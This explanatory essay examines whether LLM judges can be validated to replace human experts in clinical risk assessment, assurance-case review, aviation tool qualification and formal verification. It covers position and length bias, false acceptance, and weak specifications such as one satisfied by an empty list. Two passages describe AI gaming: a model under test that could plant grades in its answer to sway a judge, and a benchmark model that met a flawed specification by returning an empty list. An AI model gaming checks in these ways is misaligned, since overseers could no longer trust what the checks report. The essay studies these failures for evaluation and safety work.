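# Validating automatic judges before they replace human judgment in safety-critical work and formal verification

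## Automatic judges, safety-critical work and formal verification

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from large amounts of text to answer written instructions with text. An LLM judge, or automatic judge, is an LLM used to score or accept another system's output against written criteria. Developers use judges to grade chatbots, summaries, medical advice and computer code, and some organisations would like to use them for decisions that experts used to make. Before a judge replaces an expert, it needs validation, meaning evidence that it is accurate enough for one named task and setting. Validation is most needed in safety-critical work, where an error can cause serious harm. The need is different in formal verification, a branch of computer science in which a machine checks mathematical proofs about programs, but someone still has to decide whether the proofs are about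 the right properties.

### What goes into a judge and what comes out

The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function that takes one or more items and a context, and returns a score, a label, a ranking, a preference between two answers, or a written explanation. The context holds the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some worked examples. The prompts in *JudgeMoE* (2026), which covers tasks from summarisation to translation, contain the usual parts: the judge's role and criterion, the source text, the output to score, sometimes a correct answer for comparison, and the allowed range of scores.

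An automatic judge is a model plus the software around it. *Model Grading*, from the UK AI Security Institute, documents the parts of the ready-made judge in Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI systems. A template combines the original question, the answer to be graded, a criterion (for instance, that the answer should name Paris as the capital of France) and instructions to reason first and finish with a grade, C for correct or I for incorrect. A small program then searches the judge's text for the last grade and records it. It ignores earlier grades because the judge may have copied them from the answer, where a model under test could have planted them. If the program finds no readable grade, the item gets no score and is left out of the average. This is a minor nuisance in a research table, but in a clinic somebody has to decide beforehand whether an unreadable grade blocks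 the item or lets it through.

Sampling settings can also affect a judge's grades. A language model usually picks its next word partly at random, and a number called the temperature controls how much randomness there is. The default temperature is often well above zero, so a borderline answer can pass in one run and fail in the next. Setting it to zero reduces these disagreements but doesn't always remove them. Inspect also lets the user put several judge models on a panel, which accepts a grade only if more than half of the models return it. If the user doesn't name a judge model, the model under test grades its own answers by default.

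Changing any of these parts makes a different judge, even if the underlying model stays the same. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a study in which GPT-4o graded answers to medical questions on a scale from 0 to 3. With the first prompt, its average error was 1.20. Expert-annotated examples reduced the error to 0.94, and scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. Reporting only that GPT-4o graded the answers would not distinguish these three setups, which is why *LLJ Cards* (2026), a checklist for reporting on judges, has entries for the model's version and access date, its settings, the prompt's structure and how the final score is produced.

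### Why judges spread

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its common name, LLM-as-a-judge, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chat assistants on open-ended questions, which have no answer key and are hard for rule-based programs to grade. Human evaluation was the gold standard but "exceptionally slow and costly", so they had GPT-4 judge the answers in three ways: choosing the better of two, scoring a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. They compared its verdicts with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous models. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

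That figure did much to make judges respectable, but it measures agreement about which chatbot answer people prefer, which is very different from agreement about whether a dose is safe. The same paper reported weakness in mathematics and biases, such as a bias toward whichever answer came first. On ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in only 3. The sample is tiny and the model dates from 2023, but the results suggest how much can depend on whether the judge has a correct answer to compare with.

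Volume has since become the main argument for automatic judges. A team that tests many models on thousands of open-ended items cannot have experts read every answer, and it wants to apply the same standard to each model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives scale and consistency as the two advantages in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance also warns that the decision to automate can push evaluators towards whatever a machine scores easily and away from what they meant to measure.

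### What rests on the verdict

The same judge can serve different purposes. In research, it compares models, and a wrong verdict slightly shifts a ranking. An organisation may also use a judge to decide whether to release a new system. The judge grades the system's outputs on many test cases, and the organisation releases the system if the total is good enough. Or the judge may rule on live cases one at a time, as when a chatbot's reply reaches a patient only if the judge passes it.

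The accuracy a judge needs differs between these uses, because opposite errors can cancel out in a total but not in a single case. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested a judge on an AI system's answers to questions from surgical patients. The judge agreed with physicians on 93.1% of its classifications, and its errors did not bias the overall assessment of the system in either direction. That is encouraging for decisions about the system as a whole. In live use, however, roughly 7 verdicts in 100 still differ from the physicians', and wrongly blocking a good answer in one case does not help a patient who receives a bad answer in another.

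According to *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a judge used in a working clinic is part of the care as well as a measuring instrument, but most of the evidence about such judges comes from archived cases and benchmarks. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) sorts uses into risk tiers from A to C, with stricter requirements for evidence, safeguards and oversight at each step.

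Sometimes only part of a system is safety-critical. *Formal Methods*, an explainer from the software assurance company Galois, gives the example of an airliner, where a failure of the entertainment screens merely annoys people but a failure of the flight controls can kill everyone on board. Aviation therefore holds flight-control software to a strict standard, DO-178C. Medicine has similar contrasts. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) considers LLM agents that draft the risk assessment before an operation. They must, for example, catch any past treatment with bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to high concentrations of oxygen. This treatment can be hard to find in the patient's record, and missing it could seriously harm the patient.

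The nurses at the pre-operative clinic, the surgeon, the oncologist and the anaesthetist on the morning of surgery could each catch that omission before it harms the patient. A judge can assist the nurse by flagging possible gaps in the draft while the nurse reads the record as before. If it then fails to flag the missing bleomycin, the patient is about as safe as without the judge, provided the nurse does not read less carefully because of it. A judge can also substitute for the nurse, so that a draft it accepts goes forward without anyone at the clinic checking it. The same failure is then more dangerous, because the patient has lost one of the checks that could have caught it.

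Evidence that an automatic judge helps human reviewers does not show that it can replace them. The GPT-4o judge in *Artificial Authority* caught some errors that human reviewers had overlooked, including medicines that do not treat asthma in an answer about asthma medication. That is a good reason to add the judge as a second reader, but replacing the reviewers also requires knowing how many errors they would catch that the judge would miss. The incentive to replace them is economic, since a judge saves clinicians very little time if they recheck every verdict.

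### Formal verification and the empty list

Software engineers mostly find faults by testing, which checks only a sample of possible inputs. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues show in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* how this can miss rare faults. If a program fails on one input in 10,000 and a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random, the chance that every test passes is (1 − 0.0001)^1000, or about 90%. Formal verification instead uses a proof that covers all inputs.

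A sorting function is enough to show the steps. Somebody wants a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order. That wish, in ordinary language, is the requirement. An engineer turns it into a formal specification, a statement in a mathematical language of what the program must satisfy. Suppose the engineer writes:

> For every list *xs*, the output *f*(*xs*) is in ascending order.

The next pieces are the program *f* and a proof, which is a chain of logical steps from the program's text to the specification. The last piece is the proof checker, software that mechanically checks whether the proof establishes the formal statement. Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are well-known examples.

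Suppose *f* ignores its input and always returns the empty list. A list is out of order only if a larger element comes before a smaller one, and the empty list has no elements, so the output is always in order. This proof is complete and valid, and the checker accepts it. The program satisfies its specification but is useless. The error was made in translating the requirement into a specification, a step the checker does not verify.

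The repair is to say that the output must also contain the input's elements, and even this is easy to get slightly wrong. The specification in F*'s *Case Study*, a tutorial on sorting for the F* language, deliberately stops short: a program may keep only one copy of a number that occurs several times. The full version, as in *Specifications in Practice*, a lesson for students of Lean, requires the output to be in order and to be a permutation of the input, with the same elements the same number of times. For the input [2, 1, 2], the three versions let through different outputs:

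| Specification | [ ] | [1, 2] | [1, 2, 2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| In order, same members | rejected | accepted | accepted |
| In order, permutation of the input | rejected | rejected | accepted |

Weak specifications are also dangerous partly because they are easier to prove. In a study of novices using an automatic verifier (*The AutoProof Verifier*, 2015), every group with consistent specifications proved that its sorting routine returned some ordered list. They had far more trouble proving the permutation property, that the output contains the same elements as the input. Some groups changed the specification without understanding it and ended up with conditions that contradicted each other. No situation can meet contradictory assumptions, so any program passes such a specification, which is called vacuous.

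An empty list has also satisfied a faulty specification outside the classroom. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. One specification was meant to describe sorting a list and removing duplicates. It required that a number be in the output exactly when it was in the input and occurred once in the output. A model returned the empty list with a proof, and the checker accepted it. With an empty output, both sides of "exactly when" are false for every number, so the requirement is met. Any sorted selection from the input without repeats would also have passed. The mistake was to make "occurred once" part of the condition for being in the output instead of a separate requirement, and a hurried reader could easily miss it.

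The team then inspected five random successes by hand for each language and source. Roughly 9% of the specifications behind them were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from one formal language to another. An LLM judge had already compared the translations with their originals. Not all of these flaws were errors by the judge, since some originals were themselves too weak, but its approval did not guarantee a good specification.

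Even teaching material can illustrate the gap between a formal specification and the requirement behind it. Galois' explainer imagines a reactor that must shut down when its temperature leaves a safe range, and gives a function with a provable specification that readings below 2,200 are valid and all others are not. A range normally has a lower limit too. If the requirement included one, the function would wrongly accept a reading of minus 5,000 degrees from a broken sensor, yet still provably meet its specification. Perhaps the writers wanted only the upper limit, but we cannot tell from the formal text. Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on this kind of proof, explains that students cannot prove they have the right specification, because the requirement is an informal idea in someone's mind.

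Proofs used to take so much work that few engineers got far enough to worry about whether the specification was right. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, a blog post on AI and formal verification, recalls that the operating-system kernel seL4 had 8,700 lines of code in 2009 and took 20 person-years to prove correct. Language models greatly reduce that work, and their mistakes in proofs do little harm because the checker rejects invalid proofs. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to writing the specification, and regards losses in translation between ordinary and formal language as a manageable risk. An LLM judge is an obvious candidate for managing that risk.

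### False acceptance and false rejection

A judge that checks whether a formal specification is faithful, meaning that it matches the requirement's meaning, can make two kinds of error. For the requirement "sort this list", a false acceptance would be passing a specification that demands only an ordered output. A false rejection would be turning down the correct specification, which also requires the output to be a permutation of the input.

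False rejections often come from differences in wording. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) gives an example from the same sort-and-deduplicate task. The reference specification asks for a permutation of the input without its duplicates, in nondecreasing order. The candidate asks for no duplicates, strictly increasing order and the same members as the input. The two are equivalent, but an exact comparison scored the candidate zero, and so did an automated search for a proof of equivalence. Both are mechanical measures, not LLM judges. The second zero means only that the search found no proof, so treating it as a "wrong" verdict would falsely reject a good specification.

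The false acceptance rate is the share of faulty items that the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items that it rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, a single accuracy figure can hide a large gap between them. In a hypothetical batch of 200 specifications, 40 are faulty and 160 are correct. A judge that accepts 6 of the faulty ones and rejects 8 of the correct ones is right 93% of the time. Its false rejection rate is 5%, but its false acceptance rate is 15%.

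The literature has no settled names for these errors, and a false acceptance may be called either a false negative or a false positive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* calls an undetected unsafe output a false negative, because it counts a detected problem as a "positive". Amrollahi and colleagues call a faulty program that passes its tests a false positive, because they count a pass as a "positive".

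The two errors also have different consequences. A false rejection sends a sound specification back to its author, who loses some time. After a false acceptance, the prover receives the ordering-only specification and returns a valid proof. If the judge has replaced the expert who used to read specifications, no later step in the verification compares the specification with the requirement again.

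## Why assessors want validation before a judge replaces a person

A clinic that replaces the nurse who reads its risk assessments with an automatic judge exchanges a check it knows from experience for one it does not. Safety assessors therefore conclude that the clinic should first gather evidence about the judge. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Kester Clegg and colleagues at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary apply this reasoning to LLM judges and ask what evidence would justify removing a person from a critical task.

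### From a missing check to a burden of proof

Critical tasks usually go to qualified and experienced people, who keep standards high. Clegg and colleagues point out that, as a result, there may be little or no data on the errors that can occur in these tasks or how severe they are. For example, a clinic that has never harmed a patient through a missed drug history probably has no record of the histories its nurses nearly missed, so it has no ready list of faults on which to test an automatic replacement.

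A list of human mistakes would not be enough anyway, because language models make some mistakes that people do not. Clegg and colleagues mention a radiology system whose model made up dose suggestions for contrast agent, the substance that makes tissue stand out on a scan. The error rate fell from 8% to zero once the model could look up vetted documents. Errors of this kind can be fixed, but somebody has to know to look for them, and a reviewer used to human work may not.

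How much harm an error does depends on its context. Clegg and colleagues give an example from fault trees, diagrams of how small failures combine into an accident. Leaving out a basic event may be more or less serious than getting the logic wrong at a junction, depending on where in the tree each error falls. *Safe for Whom?*, an exploratory study of chatbots' advice on health and finance, measured the effect of context. Evaluators who knew nothing about the users rated the advice to highly vulnerable people 5 out of 7, or "safe". Evaluators who knew the users' circumstances rated the same advice 3 out of 7, or "somewhat unsafe". An LLM judge has only the context it is given, so it can misjudge the risk to a patient even when it assesses the text correctly.

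Omissions are especially hard to see. A judge can question a false statement on the page, but a risk assessment that leaves out the bleomycin history may read perfectly well. According to Clegg and colleagues, the only way to check for omissions so far is to compare the output with the source material by hand, which is the work that replacing the human was supposed to save. They also observe that most reports of adequate judges in safety-critical settings concern classification, where the judge sorts items into given categories and there is no risk of omission. A judge that reliably sorts patients' messages into urgent and routine may still be unable to tell whether a risk assessment is complete.

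A high score on a general benchmark does not help assessors much, because it comes from a different task. Even a benchmark on the right subject may test a different system from the one being assessed. *Measuring What Matters*, a framework for testing AI applications, notes that the instructions, document searches and filters around a model significantly affect how safe the finished application is.

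The judge may still do better than the nurse, but this is untested, and the usual reasons for confidence, such as a good record in the job, are missing. The burden of proof falls on the organisation that wants the change, because it has the patient records and the system and so is in the best position to run the test. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, object to the drift from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", and argue that assessors should concentrate on the use. On that view, the organisation has to show only that this clinic can rely on the model for this check, not that the model is trustworthy in general.

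### A judge in the pre-surgery clinic

Clegg and colleagues built a small simulation of a pre-surgery clinic out of LLM agents to see what such evidence might look like. One agent plays the surgeon and proposes an operation. Another plays the anaesthetist, reads the patient's record and writes a brief on the risks. Specialist agents, such as a cardiologist and a kidney specialist, write their own briefs and quote the passages of the record that support them. A judge, which the team calls the adjudicator, then scores how well the anaesthetist's brief agrees with each specialist's, from 0 to 100. In the imagined use, a human anaesthetist receives the brief and may assume that, after all this checking, it contains no critical errors.

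The score combines five weighted parts:

| Part of the score | Weight | What the judge compares |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 30% | How many of the specialist's risks the anaesthetist also lists |
| Critical items | 30% | Whether the brief obeys fixed safety rules, such as delaying surgery when potassium is too high |
| Correctness and specificity | 20% | Whether statements fit the evidence and are precise |
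| Prioritisation | 10% | Whether the most serious risks come first in both briefs |
| Actionability | 10% | Whether both briefs call for the same monitoring and the same reasons for delay |

A score of 90 or more counts as high agreement, 70 to 89 as medium and 40 to 69 as low. If the brief breaks one major safety rule, the judge may give it at most 0.4 out of 1 for critical items. If everything else is perfect, the total is still 30 + 12 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 82, which counts as medium. Because good marks for order and precision could otherwise outweigh a dangerous gap, the design also caps the total score of such a brief at 69 and sends the case to a human reviewer.

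If the anaesthetist agent and the specialist agents all overlook the bleomycin, they agree completely, the judge finds no broken rule, and the brief can score 100. No human looks at it, because the limit applies only when the system has noticed the problem. The clinic could add a rule about bleomycin, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, and long lists caused trouble. The team had to shorten most of the specialists' instructions to stop the agents from going astray, and found that short lists of safety rules made the briefs much more consistent. They expect further development to overcome this.

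The scoring was less exact than it appeared. When asked how it calculated coverage, the model gave a formula that divides the number of matched items by the number of items in the specialist's brief. But the prompt it had written for the judge contained only a looser request for a percentage of "salient risks". The paper describes coverage differently again, as a Jaccard index, which divides the matched items by all the distinct items in the two briefs. If the specialist lists 10 risks, the anaesthetist lists 12 and they share 8, the model's formula gives 0.80 and the Jaccard index gives 8/14, or 0.57. For correctness, the prompt instructed the judge to "penalise" inaccuracies but did not specify by how much. Whichever coverage formula is used, a judge will miscount the matches if it fails to recognise "SpO₂" as the patient record's "arterial oxygen saturation".

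Clegg and colleagues conclude that such judges need explicit definitions of each measure, traceable evidence, and calculations by ordinary software instead of the language model. These requirements are sensible but not enough. Software can consistently divide 8 by 10, but the language model still decides which 8 items match. A clinic also needs to know how often the whole system misses a critical risk. The paper doesn't report this rate; the team worked from a small set of patient records and deliberately left out error statistics because they depend on the model. The clinic example shows how a reassuring score can hide a fatal omission, but not how common that would be.

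### LLMs that write or review safety arguments

In safety engineering, a missed gap matters as much in an assurance case as in a risk assessment. An assurance case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptable for its intended use. The developer writes it, and a regulator or other authority decides whether to accept it. The assurance case for an air traffic control system can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, so people understandably want help.

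Graydon and Lehman (2025), who work on safety-critical aviation systems at NASA, looked for evidence supporting the use of LLMs in assurance arguments in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*. They found 14 works that proposed using LLMs to write these arguments, find possible objections to them, or translate parts of them into formal language. Twelve cited better results as a reason for using LLMs, but only 8 described a study of whether the idea worked.

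Some of those studies tested the model's knowledge of the notation for assurance cases, asking for example how many kinds of element it has. Graydon and Lehman saw little value in this, since the answers are in manuals on the internet. Other studies checked whether a model could reproduce something that people had already written. In one, a model had to find objections to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, and completely identified more than half of the objections on the human list. But the examples came from papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models may have been repeating text they were trained on. The examples were also small academic ones that leave out much of what a real aircraft project must cover. A third kind of study compared models or prompts with one another, but even the best of them may not be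 good enough.

Graydon and Lehman found no evidence that LLMs' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field. They also ask how using LLMs would affect the people involved. An engineer who supervises while an LLM drafts the argument has a new job, and nobody has measured how well engineers do it. They list 14 such questions for researchers, including whether engineers would still notice evidence against their own argument, and regard the tools as experimental until those questions are answered.

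None of the 14 works tested an LLM as a reviewer of complete assurance cases. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) did that later in the year, in *LLMs as Judges*. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published assurance cases from medicine, the car industry and computing. Each review applied one of four criteria from the notation's standard, such as whether the argument is well formed or whether its evidence is sufficient. With three prompt styles and five repetitions, there were 960 reviews.

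The models gave similar quality ratings on average but showed almost no agreement on individual cases. On a scale from 1 for a perfect case to 5 for a hopeless one, nearly all the averages lay between 2.5 and 3.7. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among several raters, so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Nine of the twelve values were negative, and the highest was 0.15. These values are rough because there were only four assurance cases, and kappa tends to be low when everyone uses the middle of the scale. Still, a developer could have learned little from one model's rating about how another would rate the same case.

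The models sometimes reported supported claims as unsupported and sometimes missed unsupported ones. One case, for a pump that delivers painkillers, used the label "G3" for both the claim that the designers had dealt with the risk of too much drug and the claim that they had dealt with the risk of too little. Only the second claim had any support. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported only the first as unsupported, while Gemini reported both. In other reviews, the models overlooked some or all of the unsupported claims, although the notation has a special mark for claims that still need work. All four models missed some of these claims, which are about the plainest kind of omission.

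The team concluded that the models can assist human reviewers but not replace them. The study supports this conclusion, but it could not measure how often a model passed a faulty case, because real assurance cases tend to be confidential and there were no reference labels. Instead, one of the researchers rated all 960 reviews for coherence, usefulness and how informative they were, following guidelines agreed with a colleague. Better instructions improved the ratings greatly. On a scale where 1 is best, GPT-4.1 averaged 3.07 with a bare prompt and 2.19 with step-by-step instructions. Much stronger models have appeared since and may well review better, but a regulator could not tell how much better from ratings of usefulness.

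### How aviation qualifies a tool

Aviation engineers have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because they also use software to check software. DO-178C prescribes reviews and tests for aircraft software. A companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification, which is meant to ensure that a tool that takes over some of that work gives at least as much confidence as the work it replaces.

Under aerospace rules, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. *Tool Qualification Impacts* (Forum for Aeronautical Software, 2020) explains how this works in practice. Aerospace projects normally don't qualify the compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine instructions, because they test the resulting program anyway. A checking tool doesn't need qualification either if engineers independently confirm what it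 was supposed to check, in which case it assists them rather than replacing them.

How much evidence the applicant must supply depends on what the tool could do wrong and how critical the software is. DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D, and sets out three criteria for tools. Together they determine the tool qualification level (TQL), with TQL-1 the most demanding:

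| Criterion | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the applicant uses its result to drop or reduce other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, and the applicant relies on it only for the check it performs | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

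TQL-1 involves 76 objectives and TQL-5 only 14. *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (Pothon, 2013) explains why criterion 2 can be stricter than criterion 3. DO-178C relies on several layers of checking because each may catch what another misses. An applicant who drops a layer because of a tool's result is claiming that the tool is thorough enough to make that layer unnecessary, and needs more evidence for that claim.

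If an applicant used an LLM judge only to compare formal specifications with requirements for flight software, the judge would probably come under criterion 3 and need only TQL-5. TQL-5 does not require the applicant to document how the tool was developed, so the opacity of language models would not by itself rule the judge out. If the applicant also dropped some later tests because the judge had approved the specifications, the judge would need TQL-4 for level A or B software. TQL-4 requires a description of everything the tool does and verification that the tool matches that description. It is hard to imagine anyone writing such a description for a general-purpose language model.

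Qualification also covers whether the tool suits the job. Pothon describes two validation objectives. Reviewers check whether the user's stated requirements for the tool are complete and relevant to what the applicant wants to claim. Then the user runs the tool in its working environment to see whether it meets the project's needs. Approval applies to a particular system, so a tool approved for one aircraft is not automatically approved for the next.

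LLMs fit this scheme badly, mainly because their output varies. According to *ESBMC* (2026), a survey about a program-checking tool and its combination with LLMs, certification standards assume that the same input always produces the same output. A language model's output can vary because of random sampling, the way a provider groups requests for processing, or an unannounced update to the model. The Forum for Aeronautical Software mentions the means of ensuring a tool's determinism among the things that can affect qualification, even at TQL-5. A deterministic tool that passes a test once will pass it every time, as long as nobody changes the tool or its environment. An LLM judge might later fail the same test, so the applicant needs many more observations to estimate how often it would fail.

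Repeatability would not be enough, though, because a judge with fixed settings could overlook the same faulty specification every time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a deeper mismatch between aviation practice and machine learning in general. Aviation engineers trace each piece of a program back to a requirement, but a neural network's behaviour comes from its training data and weights, which no requirements document specifies.

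Seres (2025), in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, calls qualification under DO-330 "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres works for a company that sells LLM tools to aerospace engineers, so this statement goes against the company's commercial interest, though its product is designed around the problem. The product tracks everything an LLM has produced and whether a person has reviewed it, which returns the LLM to the role of assistant. Seres also gives an example of an error a reviewer might have to catch. An engineer asks an LLM for a test of a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The generated test calculates the expected temperature by calling the same function, then confirms that the two results are equal, so it passes even if the conversion is wrong.

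Carmakers follow a different standard, ISO 26262, based on a similar idea. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how well they could control it. The rating determines how rigorous and independent the safety work must be, and the standard separately requires confidence in the software tools. ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

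### Experts make mistakes too

The obvious objection is that this argument overrates people, and that it seems unfair to demand proof only from the machine. Nurses miss things, and experts disagree with one another. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… ..would AI do any better?*, starts from the difficulties people have and asks, "Why did I prefer the 'worse' safety report?"

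The objection is right that a judge does not have to be perfect to replace a person, and aviation does not expect it to be. Pothon recalls that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage tools, since they can be more reliable than people at some kinds of analysis, and asked that they be at least as dependable as the manual process. But someone has to make that comparison. Graydon and Lehman reject the argument that automation is good because humans err, partly because the remaining human has to supervise the tool, and people may be worse at supervising than at doing the work themselves. They also ask whether the old process is the only alternative. If a model is useful because it has learned common objections to safety arguments, a checklist of those objections might help a human reviewer as much. Human error therefore makes validation harder, because the organisation has to measure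 its people as well as its judge.

A nurse can be hired after an examination and a probation period because a person who passes a nursing examination can usually do many related things that were not in it. Nobody has shown the same for a model that passes, which is why Graydon and Lehman learned so little from the quizzes about notation. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety includes the principle of treating AI as a tool and not as a human, with clear responsibility for its use.

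RAND, an American research organisation, has produced evidence in favour of LLM judges. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of instructing them on four sets of material that experts had scored. The simplest, a single prompt containing the scoring guide, generally worked best. The team also compared GPT-4.1 with people who were not experts. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants with little biology graded answers to specialised biology questions. On the essays, the non-experts were off by an average of 16% of the scale, and the judge by 3 percentage points less. On the biology questions, the judge was closer to the experts than the non-experts were by 5.3 points in a simple comparison. After the team allowed for differences between individual graders, that gap fell to 1.5 points, which could easily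 be due to chance. The team roughly estimated that the judge used less than a thousandth as much time and money.

For large research projects that hire non-experts to grade answers, this is a good reason to switch, and RAND recommends doing so. It is a much weaker reason for the pre-surgery clinic to switch. Three graders per task is a very small sample, as the team acknowledges. More importantly, the clinic would be replacing experts, and this study treated the experts' scores as the correct answers, so the judge could not score better than them. The average distance from the experts' scores also doesn't show whether the judge was too lenient or too strict, or whether it passed the few answers that mattered most.

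The same results are strong evidence against trusting a judge on its general reputation. In one of RAND's sets, the judge had to score how far chatbots had complied with requests for harmful help. GPT-4.1 was off by about 10% of the scale with the simple prompt, but by 47% with a prompt that an optimisation program had tuned to reduce errors. The team suspects that the artificial examples used for tuning were unlike the real ones. Yet GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version of the same model, did about equally well with either kind of prompt. On the biology questions, another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, did worse than the non-experts with the simple prompt. A ranking of the models would not have predicted this pattern. RAND's researchers encourage anyone who builds a test with such a judge to validate it against experts in the field before using it.

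Delay is a more serious objection in practice. Organisations often want judges because they are short of staff, and some work goes unchecked while they collect evidence. Suppose a clinic's nurses have time to read only 60 of every 100 risk assessments, and find 90% of the dangerous omissions in those they read. The clinic then catches 54% of all dangerous omissions. A judge that reads all 100 and finds 70% would catch more, even though it misses a larger share of the omissions in what it reads. If the nurses read 60 and the judge read the other 40, the clinic would catch 82%.

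This hypothetical example weakens the argument for validating a judge before using it, because where nobody was checking, even a mediocre judge may help, provided that its approval does not make people downstream less careful. Replacing the nurses, however, is justified only if the judge finds more than 54% of the omissions, which the clinic cannot know without measuring. In the meantime, the clinic can use the judge on the unread assessments and compare its verdicts with the nurses' on the rest. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who now have to justify using AI, will in future have to justify not using it. They would need the same measurements to justify either choice.

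Finally, these studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and their successors are much better. Some of the sceptics' reasoning is therefore no longer a safe basis for decisions about current models. Clegg and colleagues take it as widely recognised that LLMs reason poorly, and Graydon and Lehman treat LLMs as systems that repeat patterns without any regard for truth.

Most of the argument does not need those claims. The premise about errors that only models make is the most likely to weaken as models improve, because better models may make fewer of them and the evidence for it has always consisted of examples. A clinic can partly solve the context problem by giving the judge the whole patient record. Omissions remain a problem wherever the output is open-ended, because even a very capable judge has to search the source for what the output left out. The premise about general scores is the strongest,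 because in RAND's results changing only the prompt could multiply a judge's error almost fivefold.

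## How judges go wrong

### Position and length

The easiest fault to find in a judge is a preference for answers in one position. A tester shows the judge two answers, then shows them again in the opposite order. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, its verdicts contradict each other and at least one is wrong. This test doesn't need reference labels, which are expert verdicts that testers usually compare with the judge's verdicts.

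*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges on four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs designed to mislead judges, swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts. It still changed 14.7% of the verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges.

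*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) made a much larger comparison, collecting about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. One of its benchmarks, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers, with objective labels showing which answer in each pair is correct. On JudgeBench, swapping the order of the two answers changed 38% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, but only about 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's and Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

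The layout of the prompt can determine which position a judge favours. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges choose between two summaries of the same news article. Swapping the summaries changed between 24% and 53% of the choices, depending on the judge and the layout. Most judges tended to choose the summary next to the article, which was the first when the article came before the summaries and the second when it came after. The team suspects that judges rely on position when they cannot tell two summaries apart, but the pairs whose verdicts changed after the swap were hardly more alike than the rest.

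A model can therefore look neutral in one test and badly biased in another. When Norman and colleagues showed Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, the first position's share of wins was within about 4 percentage points of 50%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used pairs of summaries, the same model chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first in both orders only once.

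Running every comparison in both orders exposes position bias, and letting the judge call a tie reduces it. In Zarei and colleagues' tests, allowing ties and telling the judge to assess each criterion separately together cut contradictions between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Position bias matters less when a clinic asks a judge to accept or reject a single risk assessment, since there is no second assessment to favour.

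Bias toward longer answers is harder to test for, because a longer answer may be better. In the same study of summaries, the longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. After the models rewrote their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, the longer one won only 57%. Norman and colleagues found almost no link between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges. However, they used chatbot answers and a single set of instructions, and they warn against assuming that the problem has gone away.

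In a cleaner test, Yang and colleagues padded answers with generic, harmless text, which adds length without adding quality. Their measure of bias was 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax releases, so even the better judges gave some credit for padding.

Judges may also favour answers from their own model family. *AgentLens* (2026) tested this on coding work by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using each model as the judge. Switching judges changed the scores by about 4% of the possible range, and both judges gave GPT-5.5's work higher scores on average. An effect of that size would mainly matter in close comparisons.

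### Leniency towards wrong answers

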